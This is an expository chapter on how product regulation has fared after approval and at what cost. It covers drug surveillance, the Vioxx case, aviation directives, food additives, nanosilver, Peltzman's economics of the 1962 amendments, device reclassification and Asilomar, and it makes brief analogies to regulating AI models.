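Even an honest and competent review lets some harmful products through. How much damage they do depends on how quickly somebody notices and acts. If a product causes r extra injuries per user each year, N people use it, and it stays on sale unchanged for T years, the total number of injuries is roughly

r × N × T

Suppose a drug with two million users causes one extra heart attack a year for every 1,000 of them. It will cause 10,000 heart attacks if regulators take five years to stop the harm, and 4,000 if they take two. That time includes detecting the harm, establishing that the drug is the cause, and changing how doctors use it or taking it off the market.

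This total is part of C₁, the harm from a false approval in the expected-loss formula. If better monitoring halved C₁ for the hay fever drug discussed earlier, the best false-approval rate would rise from about 2% to about 3%. A regulator that can correct its mistakes quickly can therefore approve products on somewhat weaker evidence, which is the rationale for accelerated approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that the power to remove a product makes the original approval reversible in practice, but this power is little help once an organism that reproduces has been released.

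### Reports and records

Post-market surveillance means collecting evidence about harm after a product is in use. For medicines, it relies heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator about a suspected side effect. The FDA has been processing about six million reports a year on all the products it regulates. In March 2026 it began merging seven databases of these reports into one, which publishes them in real time instead of quarterly. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new database did not change what companies must submit, so outsiders mainly see the same reports sooner.

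Analysts search the reports for harms that come up unusually often with one drug. If 3% of the reports on a drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of the reports on other drugs, the sixfold difference warrants investigation. But analysts cannot tell from the reports how common the harm is, because the reports do not count the people who took the drug safely, and doctors and patients probably fail to report more than 90% of serious reactions.

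This method works best for unusual injuries, such as the limb defects that thalidomide caused, and badly for common diseases. If a drug raises the heart attack rate among elderly patients by half, two out of three heart attacks in its users would have happened anyway, so their doctors have little reason to suspect the drug.

Regulators can instead search insurance claims or medical records, which also cover patients who came to no harm. A 2007 law required the FDA to build such a system, called Sentinel. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) reports that the system was receiving new data on 128.7 million people in April 2024. The FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 11 new safety signals from 2022 to 2024. One began with a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on a beta-blocker. The agency used Sentinel to estimate how often this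 happened to children taking beta-blockers, and then approved new warnings.

Insurance claims show that a patient filled a prescription and went to hospital, but they often don't show whether the patient smoked or how severe the illness was. The FDA judged Sentinel's main analysis system inadequate for 333 of the 579 safety concerns it considered from 2016 to 2024, mostly because of gaps like these.

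### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. It was supposed to cause fewer ulcers and less stomach bleeding than older arthritis drugs. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate in November 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken it in the trials before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. David Graham, a scientist in the agency's drug-safety office, disagreed. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he described an earlier Merck study with a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks.

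After approval, Merck compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in the VIGOR trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial ended in March 2000. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen.

VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen rather than a placebo, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not go without pain relief for months. Its results could therefore mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. According to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial's investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart as aspirin does.

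A simple calculation shows how strong that protection would have had to be. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%. Aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. The numbers were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 1.68 to about 20. But even at the lower end, naproxen would have had to prevent

1 − 1/1.68 ≈ 40%

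of heart attacks. Naproxen may have explained part of the difference, but it was an unlikely explanation for all of it.

The published article also left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the journal's editors, reported that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. Even without them, the count was an alarming 17 heart attacks on Vioxx to 4 on naproxen, but the article presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen.

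Merck gave the results to the FDA in June 2000, according to Senator Grassley (2004). The agency's advisers discussed them in February 2001, but the label did not change until April 2002. The FDA could not order a new label, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck (Taylor, 2005, *FDA lacks power to require drug label changes*). The new text described the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the highest dose. It did not appear under "Warnings", and Graham testified that it did not change how often doctors prescribed that dose.

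The dispute ended with a trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues compared 1,287 patients on Vioxx with 1,299 on placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots affected 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. The safety board halted the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

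Vioxx was on sale for 64 months, and the FDA had the VIGOR results for 51 of them. So detecting the harm took much less of T than agreeing on its cause and acting on it.

More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx. Graham estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He got this range by applying the risks in Merck's trials to ordinary patients, many of whom presumably took lower doses or stopped sooner. His own study of medical records suggested nearly 28,000, which he considered very conservative.

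Medical records might have helped settle the question earlier. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) found a strong signal in European records from the third quarter of 2000. The World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports showed none until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93% of the heart attacks in that database had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards, perhaps because of publicity and lawsuits. The analysis of the European records did not correct for other differences between patients, so part of the early signal may have been spurious.

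*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) did adjust for such differences, using British records. Two years of data were enough to show a risk when the study compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's earlier use. Comparing these patients with other Vioxx users required three years of data. Over the whole period, the estimated increase in risk was 83% with the first method and 18% with the second, so Merck and the FDA could have disputed the size of the risk. Both research teams also already knew which drug and which harm to look for.

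Graham blamed the FDA's structure for the delay. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to restrict it, so restricting it meant admitting a mistake. He also objected that the agency treated an approved drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it was not. That standard protects patients from useless drugs before approval, but it protects the product when applied to evidence of harm afterwards. An 80% chance that a common painkiller causes heart attacks should be enough for some restriction.

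Kweder said the FDA had worked "actively and vigorously" with Merck and had required the careful monitoring that exposed the risk. Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, replied for the company that any suggestion of impropriety was "simply false". In 2011 Merck agreed to plead guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

The withdrawal of Vioxx was open to dispute. Some patients had found that nothing else worked, and in February 2005 an FDA panel voted narrowly to let the drug return for limited use, but Merck never brought it back.

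### New powers and unfinished studies

The 2007 law also let the FDA order label changes and require new studies when it learns of a serious risk. Labels can now change faster. The agency announced new warnings about long-term opioid use in July 2025, and the labels changed that December, according to FDA's *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence*. The Vioxx label had taken 14 months to change after the advisers' meeting. Monitoring can also justify loosening the conditions on a drug's use. In June 2025, after reviewing Sentinel data and other evidence, the FDA ended a special safety programme for the schizophrenia drug clozapine that had made regular blood tests a condition of treatment.

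Companies have been slower to finish the follow-up studies they committed to. Moore and Furberg report in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* that by 2013 companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments for drugs approved in 2008 and had submitted results for eight more. Five of the 20 drugs had meanwhile received new or stronger boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a label. The later studies mattered more for the drugs with expedited reviews, because their efficacy trials had a median of only 104 patients taking the drug, compared with 580 for the others.

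More recent figures are only slightly better. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives the status in September 2024 of studies that the agency required, or that companies agreed to do, in the 2018 fiscal year:

| Status | Required studies (316) | Agreed studies (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Results submitted | 6% | 6% |
| Under way, on schedule | 10% | 2% |
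| Not yet due to start | 4% | 0% |
| Delayed | 24% | 10% |
| Released by the FDA | 20% | 13% |

The FDA releases a company from a study if the study is no longer feasible or useful, or if the product is no longer on the market. Companies probably agree most readily to studies that are easy to do, which may be why they finish more of the studies they agree to than of those they are required to do. Required studies often involve children, who are hard to recruit, and studies in children make up about half of the 489 required studies now behind schedule. But difficulty with recruitment cannot excuse all the neglect, since the FDA received no progress report for 13% of the products that had one due that year.

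Europe has had similar trouble. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* examines cancer drugs a median of about seven years after approval. Where European approvals carried obligations, companies had met all of them in half the cases, but on time in only one. In the United States, companies had met their obligations on time for five of 17 approvals and late for eight.

### Airworthiness directives, incident reports and grounding

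Airlines are legally required to follow an airworthiness directive, whereas doctors were free to ignore the Vioxx label. The FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design. The directive may require an inspection, a new part or a limit on how pilots fly the aircraft. The deadline can be anywhere from before the next flight to years away. Each flight after the deadline without the required work is a separate violation. An owner can propose another fix, but must show that it is just as safe.

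If inspections and repairs are not enough, the FAA can ground the whole fleet. In May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Investigators traced the failure to a maintenance shortcut that had cracked the structure holding the engine. Inspectors then found similar damage on several other DC-10s. The FAA grounded the type in June and let it fly again 37 days later, with new inspection rules.

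Regulators also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

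The government set up a confidential national reporting system in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA is a better recipient than the FAA because it cannot punish anyone. The FAA generally does not fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

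A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents to prevent further ones, while courts decide liability. It can criticise the FAA's certification decisions as freely as an airline's mistakes. Graham thought the FDA lacked this separation. However, the board can only recommend changes, and the FAA can be slow to act on them. After the fuel tank of a TWA 747 exploded in 1996, killing 230 people, the board took less than five months to call for less flammable tanks, but the FAA didn't issue its final rule until 2008.

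Aviation has large advantages in the early steps. An airliner crash is obvious, while a heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other heart attack. Recorders preserve the last minutes of the flight, and investigators can examine the wreckage. Each aircraft has a serial number, a registered owner and a maintenance history, so the FAA can find every other aircraft with the same part. The FAA also has a good count of flights, so it can calculate how often accidents happen. Spontaneous drug reports don't allow this because they don't show how many people took the drug.

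Regulators do not always withdraw a product when they know that it poses a serious risk. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

### Titanium dioxide in food

Regulators have almost none of these advantages when they monitor food additives. Manufacturers have used titanium dioxide, known in Europe as E171, to whiten sweets, icing and chewing gum for more than half a century. Nearly everyone has eaten it, and no database records how much each person has eaten, so researchers cannot easily compare people who ate it with people who did not. Spontaneous reports are useless for detecting a cancer that might appear decades later. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on laboratory and animal studies.

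In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed the food additive E171 (titanium dioxide) and found no reason for alarm, but asked for more data. In May 2021 it concluded that it could no longer consider E171 safe in food. The body absorbs very little titanium dioxide, but the particles may accumulate. In some studies they broke DNA strands or damaged chromosomes, though they did not cause gene mutations. The authority could not identify a safe particle size or dose, so it could not rule out damage to genetic material (genotoxicity).

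France had already suspended the additive E171 in 2020. The European Union banned it in food in early 2022 and gave companies six months to adapt. Less than half of the particles in E171 are under 100 nanometres, so it would not normally meet the European definition of a nanomaterial. The ban applied to E171 by name and did not depend on that definition.

Regulators elsewhere reviewed much the same evidence and disagreed. Canada's health department pointed out in 2022 that many of the worrying studies had used specially dispersed particles in water, which may behave differently from particles in food. It gave more weight to a long study in which rats and mice ate large amounts of titanium dioxide without developing more cancers. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand also saw no reason for a ban, and in 2023 the United Nations' expert committee on food additives reaffirmed that no intake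 limit was needed.

Much of the disagreement was about the burden of proof. European regulators asked whether the evidence still showed that E171 was safe, while the others mostly asked whether it showed harm. I am not confident from the evidence that eating it harms anyone. But the European ban is easy to defend because the additive only makes food whiter, so little is lost if the ban is a mistake. The European Union still allowed titanium dioxide in medicines, where it coats and protects tens of thousands of products and a sudden ban could have caused shortages.

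### Nanosilver and conditional approval

Regulators sometimes approve a product on condition that the manufacturer provides missing data later. Silver kills bacteria, so American law treats it as a pesticide when manufacturers add it to fabrics to stop odours. In December 2011 the EPA conditionally approved a nanosilver textile treatment from the Swiss company HeiQ and asked the company to supply more toxicity data over the next four years.

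The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. EPA had estimated how much silver a toddler might take in from treated fabric, partly by chewing it, and divided a dose from animal studies by that amount. Under its own rule, a result of 1,000 or less was cause for concern. The result was exactly 1,000, but EPA concluded there was no concern. In November 2013 a federal appeals court overturned that part of the approval.

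EPA granted another conditional approval in 2015, to the company Nanosilva. The law required EPA to show that the approval was in the public interest. EPA reasoned that the product would replace older silver treatments and so reduce the total amount of silver released. In 2017 the same court threw out this approval too, because EPA had no evidence that manufacturers would switch or that they would not add nanosilver to new products.

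Both approvals stood for about two years before the court ruled. The judges found faults in EPA's reasoning, which is usually all a court can check, but did not find that nanosilver was dangerous. They reviewed the approvals only because an outside group had the money to sue. EPA was also poorly equipped to enforce its conditions. GAO found in 2013 that the agency could not reliably track whether companies with conditional pesticide approvals had submitted the required data.

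### Pre-agreed changes to medical software

Conditions can also let a product improve after release. Developers of medical software that uses machine learning often want to retrain it on new data, but the ordinary device rules require a new review for any significant change. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess the benefits and risks. A company with an approved plan doesn't need to apply again to release an update that follows it.

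Suppose a company makes a program that finds strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the program on scans from new types of machine, and to release only those versions that detect at least 90% of the strokes in a test set. The plan could not cover changing the program to detect brain tumours, because that would change its intended use.

A version that really detects 88% of strokes has more than one chance in five of reaching 90% by luck on a test set of 200 strokes. If a company tried five such versions, each on a fresh set of 200, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one passed. A good plan therefore needs large test sets and a limit on repeated attempts, as well as monitoring in hospitals, where patients may differ from those in the test.

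Congress also guarded against the gradual drift that weakened the 510(k) route. A company claiming that its new device is equivalent to an older one with a change plan must compare it with the version of the older device that the FDA originally reviewed, before any planned updates.

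## What review has cost and what it has bought

Monitoring after release lets a regulator count some of the injuries caused by its false approvals. Using the expected-loss formula to judge whether review is worthwhile also requires estimating how many good products review kept out and how much harm it prevented. Nobody can observe either directly, so economists have compared the years before and after a law, countries with different rules, and products that moved from one set of rules to another.

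### Peltzman and the 1962 amendments

The best-known attempt to measure the effects of drug review is *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973). In the United States, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a new chemical each year from 1951 to 1962. From 1963 to 1970, after Congress began to require proof that drugs work, the average was 16.1.

Some of this fall might have happened anyway, so Peltzman modelled how many drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. In the model, companies want a number of drugs that suits the size of the market, and each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between that number and the number they have. Fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Peltzman concluded that the amendments explained the whole fall.

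The loss of those drugs matters only if they were useful, so Peltzman also estimated their value from prescriptions. Suppose exaggerated advertising leads doctors to prescribe 100 packs of a new drug at $10 each, and they cut back to 60 once they have seen the results. If the other 40 packs were worth only $8 each on average, patients wasted 40 × $2 = $80. If such waste was common before the 1962 amendments, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them, and fallen more than demand for drugs introduced after the amendments. Peltzman found that the waste avoided was much smaller than the benefit lost on effective drugs that never appeared. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, and found little sign that the average new drug had improved. Replacing the prescription data with expert ratings did not change his conclusion.

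The baseline is open to doubt. It comes from only 15 annual observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. The model treats that fall as part of a cycle and predicts a recovery. If the number had stayed at 27 without the law, the law would account for a loss of about 11 drugs a year rather than 25. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors, who might have become more cautious whatever the law required.

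Prescriptions are also a doubtful measure of a drug's quality. They reflect it only if doctors can tell from their own patients whether the drug works, which is hard when most patients would have recovered anyway. After 1962 the FDA re-examined drugs it had earlier cleared for safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 30%) ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. Peltzman's article also leaves out the law's effects on safety, which he treated separately.

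### Drug lag

A comparison with Britain avoids some of these problems, because chemists in both countries faced the same scientific limits. Peltzman cites figures from William Wardell, a pharmacologist who studied the "drug lag", the delay before a drug available in one country reaches another. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one. In 1966–71 it introduced 0.52, a fall of 54% relative to Britain. Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66% for those later years.

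Britain had a safety committee from 1964, but did not legally require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the American law's effect, because British firms also dropped drugs that would not repay the cost of getting them approved in the United States. Even if the figure is 54%, something specific to the United States seems to have caused much of the decline.

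The count does not measure how the delay affected patients. British doctors could prescribe the heart drug practolol from 1970, and Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Other drugs in its class, the beta-blockers, protected the heart without causing these injuries, but the FDA did not approve one for heart attack survivors until 1981. The delay spared American patients practolol's side effects, but it also made them wait years for a benefit that beta-blockers could have given them.

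The lag later shrank and then reversed. After Congress introduced fees and review deadlines in 1992, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Of the new drugs that both American and European regulators approved from 2001 to 2010, nearly two-thirds reached the United States first. The FDA had kept its testing requirements and its power to reject drugs, so much of the old lag must have come from having too few reviewers.

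### Coronary stents in Europe and the United States

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a heart artery. Makers could sell one in Europe after a notified body assessed it, but to sell one in the United States they needed full FDA approval, which normally meant a large clinical trial. European patients got new stents sooner and had more to choose from, but their doctors knew less about each one.

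*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) used this difference to estimate the value of the extra testing. Doctors should settle quickly on how often to use a stent if a trial has already shown how good it is; otherwise, their use should shift as they learn from experience. The paper found differences between the two markets that are consistent with American doctors learning something valuable from the stricter tests.

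Grennan and Town then built a model of how doctors choose stents, how makers set prices and how testing affects both. In the model, another month of testing is worthwhile as long as doctors gain more from the information than patients and makers lose through the delay and the cost of the trial. They could not distinguish American policy from the best policy in their model, while Europe would have gained from more testing. Better monitoring after release could have raised the total benefit further.

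This is the most direct evidence that the benefits of strict review can outweigh its drawbacks. But the model's estimate of the benefit to patients is based largely on doctors' choices, as Peltzman's was, and the result covers one type of product. Stents are also unusually well suited to testing, because many patients need them and the important failures, such as a blocked artery, often appear within months or a few years.

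### Devices moved to lighter review

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need full approval, most Class II devices go through the lighter 510(k) review, and makers of most Class I devices only have to register. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device down a class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares the types that moved with similar types that did not, before and after each change. If the two groups followed similar trends before the change, a difference that appears afterwards is probably an effect of the lighter review.

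| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New firms entering | Up 600%, from 0.1 a year | Up 72%, measured by patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No clear change, but possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries after the move to Class I mainly to lawsuits. Makers could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with Class II rules, and they lost that defence when the rules no longer applied. Safety improved most at large companies, which have assets to lose, and less at small ones that could go bankrupt instead of paying damages. When the FDA released another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not change. On this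 account, the lighter review was safe because the courts took over part of the regulator's job.

The age of the technology also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to II made injuries relatively more serious only if the type was less than about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to I, the threshold was about 63 years. More than 80% of Class III types are already over 30 years old, but it would be rash to downgrade them all. The 30-year estimate is based on a small number of reclassifications, and the FDA chose those types because it thought lighter rules could control their risks.

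The economist Matthew Fiedler raised this problem in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a discussion of an earlier version of the study. Fiedler also doubted the injury figures. The FDA's database began taking reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, shortly before many of the moves to Class I. If the wider reporting added more cases for some device types than others, the comparison could show a fall in injuries that never happened. Rogers has since found a similar fall after dividing injuries by the number of procedures, but could do this for only 15 of the types that moved to Class I.

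The price result is also less precise than it looks. The estimated fall was 32% when a language model matched devices to medical procedures, but about 13% when human coders did. The increase in patents and new firms after devices moved from Class III to Class II is much better established, and Fiedler accepted it as an important lesson for regulators.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA's agreement to decide on most applications by a fixed date let researchers study hurried decisions. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, worked with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn on a 2008 study of drugs approved shortly before these deadlines. They reported that 14% of these drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new boxed warning, compared with 3% of drugs approved at other times.

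The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others. The first rate is three times the second, down from nearly five times before the correction. The rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could change them considerably.

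The most obvious objection is that the drugs approved at the last minute may have been riskier to begin with, since difficult applications take longer. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) tried to address this with a larger dataset. Approvals of priority drugs bunched in the sixth month only after the FDA acquired a six-month deadline. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a new boxed warning and about seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The link also held in a comparison with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed.

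In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli cleaned the data, allowed for other explanations, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the first study.

Two later studies support Carpenter's side. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) examined 222 products approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at month-ends and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects. This second result is harder to explain by difficult applications alone, because they are unlikely to cluster at those times.

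Fast review can still be careful, though. In the 2017 study, products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events, presumably because many were easy cases. Even if haste caused all of Carpenter's corrected difference, that is about nine extra drugs with serious problems out of 314, and patients may still have gained overall from getting the other drugs earlier. Since the rush comes from a fixed deadline, a regulator could keep most of that gain by letting reviewers extend the deadline for the few drugs that worry them.

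### Aviation's record

Airliners are very safe. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025, about one in 4.8 million. Single years vary a lot, so longer periods are more informative. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026) reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

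American airlines are safer still. From 2010 to 2025, three accidents killed passengers on their scheduled flights, or roughly one for every 45 million flights. Counting fatal cargo crashes, as the world figures do, raises the American rate to perhaps one in 20 million.

Nobody can say how much of this safety comes from certification, because every airline flies certified aircraft and there is no uncertified group to compare them with. African airlines have several times as many accidents per flight as North American ones while flying many of the same types of aircraft, which shows how much training, maintenance and air traffic control matter. Certification could still matter a lot, since poor certification might make every airline less safe. Also, when investigators trace a crash to a weak part, the regulator may order a repair, change the design rules and require new training, and nobody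 can tell afterwards which of the three prevented the next crash.

Failures of certification are easier to count than its successes. The two 737 MAX crashes caused nearly half the deaths in the 19 fatal airline accidents of 2018 and 2019.

Home-built aircraft, which Americans may fly without a type certificate, are the closest thing to a control group for certification. The National Transportation Safety Board found that in 2011 they made up about 10% of the country's private and other non-airline aircraft but had 21% of the fatal accidents. The lack of certification may explain part of the difference, but so may the builders' workmanship and the pilots' unfamiliarity with the aircraft.

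### Why nanomaterials have no comparable measure

Nanomaterials have no equivalent of an accident rate, because any harm would probably be slow to appear and hard to tell from ordinary disease. Suppose 10,000 workers handle a nanomaterial that gives one in 1,000 of them lung cancer, or ten people in all. About 600 of the workers would be expected to develop lung cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by 24, so the ten extra cases would be too few to notice.

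Researchers would also need to know who had handled which material, and regulators disagree about which powders to count. The French register records tonnes and uses, but not each worker's exposure. The available figures on notices, registrations and completed tests therefore measure what regulators and firms did, not whether anyone was healthier as a result. There has been no known disaster, but that could be because regulation worked or because the materials were mostly harmless to begin with. No one has counted the useful products that firms abandoned because of the rules.

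### Large firms and unknown entrants

Review also affects which firms can compete. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies, in which the average cost of bringing a product through full approval was $75 million, compared with $24 million for the 510(k) route. A company that expects to earn $60 million from a device before these costs would make money through the 510(k) route but lose money through full approval, however good the device was. A large company faces the same costs, but it can raise money more easily and its staff have dealt with the regulator before.

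The drug industry adapted to higher costs after 1962 by aiming at bigger markets. Peltzman found that the average drug category with an important new product accounted for 1.82% of all prescriptions before the 1962 amendments and 3.49% after them. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms and considered regulation a major cause of the higher costs and risks. Opponents of licensing for AI models similarly argue that it would favor incumbents.

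Approval can also help a newcomer, because buyers who have never heard of a firm can rely on the regulator's judgement. Suppose a drug is worth $100 to a patient if it works, and a doctor thinks an unknown firm's drug has a 50% chance of working and a famous firm's has an 80% chance. The doctor would value the first at $50 and the second at $80. If approval raises both estimates to 95%, the unknown firm's drug gains $45 in value and the famous firm's only $15. Makers of generic medicines usually have no reputation with patients, yet generics fill about 90% of American prescriptions, because the FDA vouches that they are equivalent to the original and does not require their makers to repeat the full trials.

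For established devices, the cost of review seems to matter more than the trust it gives buyers. When the FDA moved some types of device from Class III to Class II, which has lighter review, submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least regulatory experience and by about 50% among those with the most. Trust could still matter more for a new kind of product that buyers cannot judge for themselves.

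### How far the studies agree

The studies' findings are most consistent on the drawbacks of review. Fewer new drugs appeared when American review became stricter, and many more new devices appeared when it became lighter. Peltzman's baseline, the British comparison and Rogers's control groups have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

The evidence on benefits is thinner and varies more by product. Strict testing was probably worthwhile for new stents, and the FDA could probably relax its review of old, low-risk devices whose makers face lawsuits. None of the studies covered new, risky products that were exempt from all review, so they are better evidence about how strict a review should be than about whether to have one.

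Regulators could improve on this evidence cheaply. When the FDA next finds that a group of device types is ready for lighter review, it could make the change for a randomly chosen half of them first and for the rest a few years later. Researchers could then compare injuries, prices and new products between the two halves without guessing why the agency chose one type over another.

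## Biotechnology: releases that cannot be recalled

A drug or medical device harms no new patients once doctors stop using it, but an organism that breeds in the wild may keep spreading. In the formula for total harm, r × N × T, the number of people exposed (N) can therefore grow after the last sale, and the time until the harm stops (T) may be unlimited.

Such a product also reaches people who never chose it. Villagers cannot opt out of a released insect the way a patient can refuse a drug. A gene-editing therapy made for one baby is also permanent, but it stays in that child, whose parents agreed to it. Open-weight AI models are similarly hard to recall because anyone can download and copy them.

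In 2003 pollen from an engineered grass in Oregon fertilised test plants 21 kilometres away. The Scotts company had designed this creeping bentgrass for golf courses and made it resistant to a common weedkiller. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007. More than a decade after the trials, the grass was still growing along irrigation canals in eastern Oregon, although Scotts had never sold it.

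Irreversibility can change the right decision even if the odds of harm stay the same. Suppose a new organism has a 90% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit a year for 20 years, and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm a year instead. One year of use will reveal which. If the authority can then withdraw a harmful organism, the expected value of releasing it now is

0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 100 = 170

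If it cannot withdraw the organism, the value is

0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −20

If it first waits two years for research in closed laboratories to settle the question, the value is

0.9 × 180 = 162

The authority should therefore release the recallable organism at once, but wait for evidence before releasing the one that cannot be recalled. Waiting helps only if contained research can provide that evidence, which it cannot always do.

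### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether the resulting organisms were dangerous. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with this "recombinant" DNA, and researchers largely complied. The following February, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

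The scientists agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk, which they graded from minimal to high. The physical barriers ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with air locks. The biological barriers were bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists ruled out a few experiments for the time being because no existing laboratory could contain them safely. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in.

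Biological barriers were the more original idea, because they still work after an organism has escaped. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, weakened a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* so that it needed nutrients it could get only in a laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. NIH (2026) calls them a "term and condition of award", so a university that breaks them can lose its grants. Companies without federal money did not have to follow them, though many said they would.

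Tests showed that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and nobody traced an illness to recombinant DNA. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, much as the scientists at Asilomar had intended, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. Nobody can tell from the clean record whether the strict early rules prevented an accident or were unnecessary. But they slowed research for only a few years, a modest burden when nobody could yet estimate the risk.

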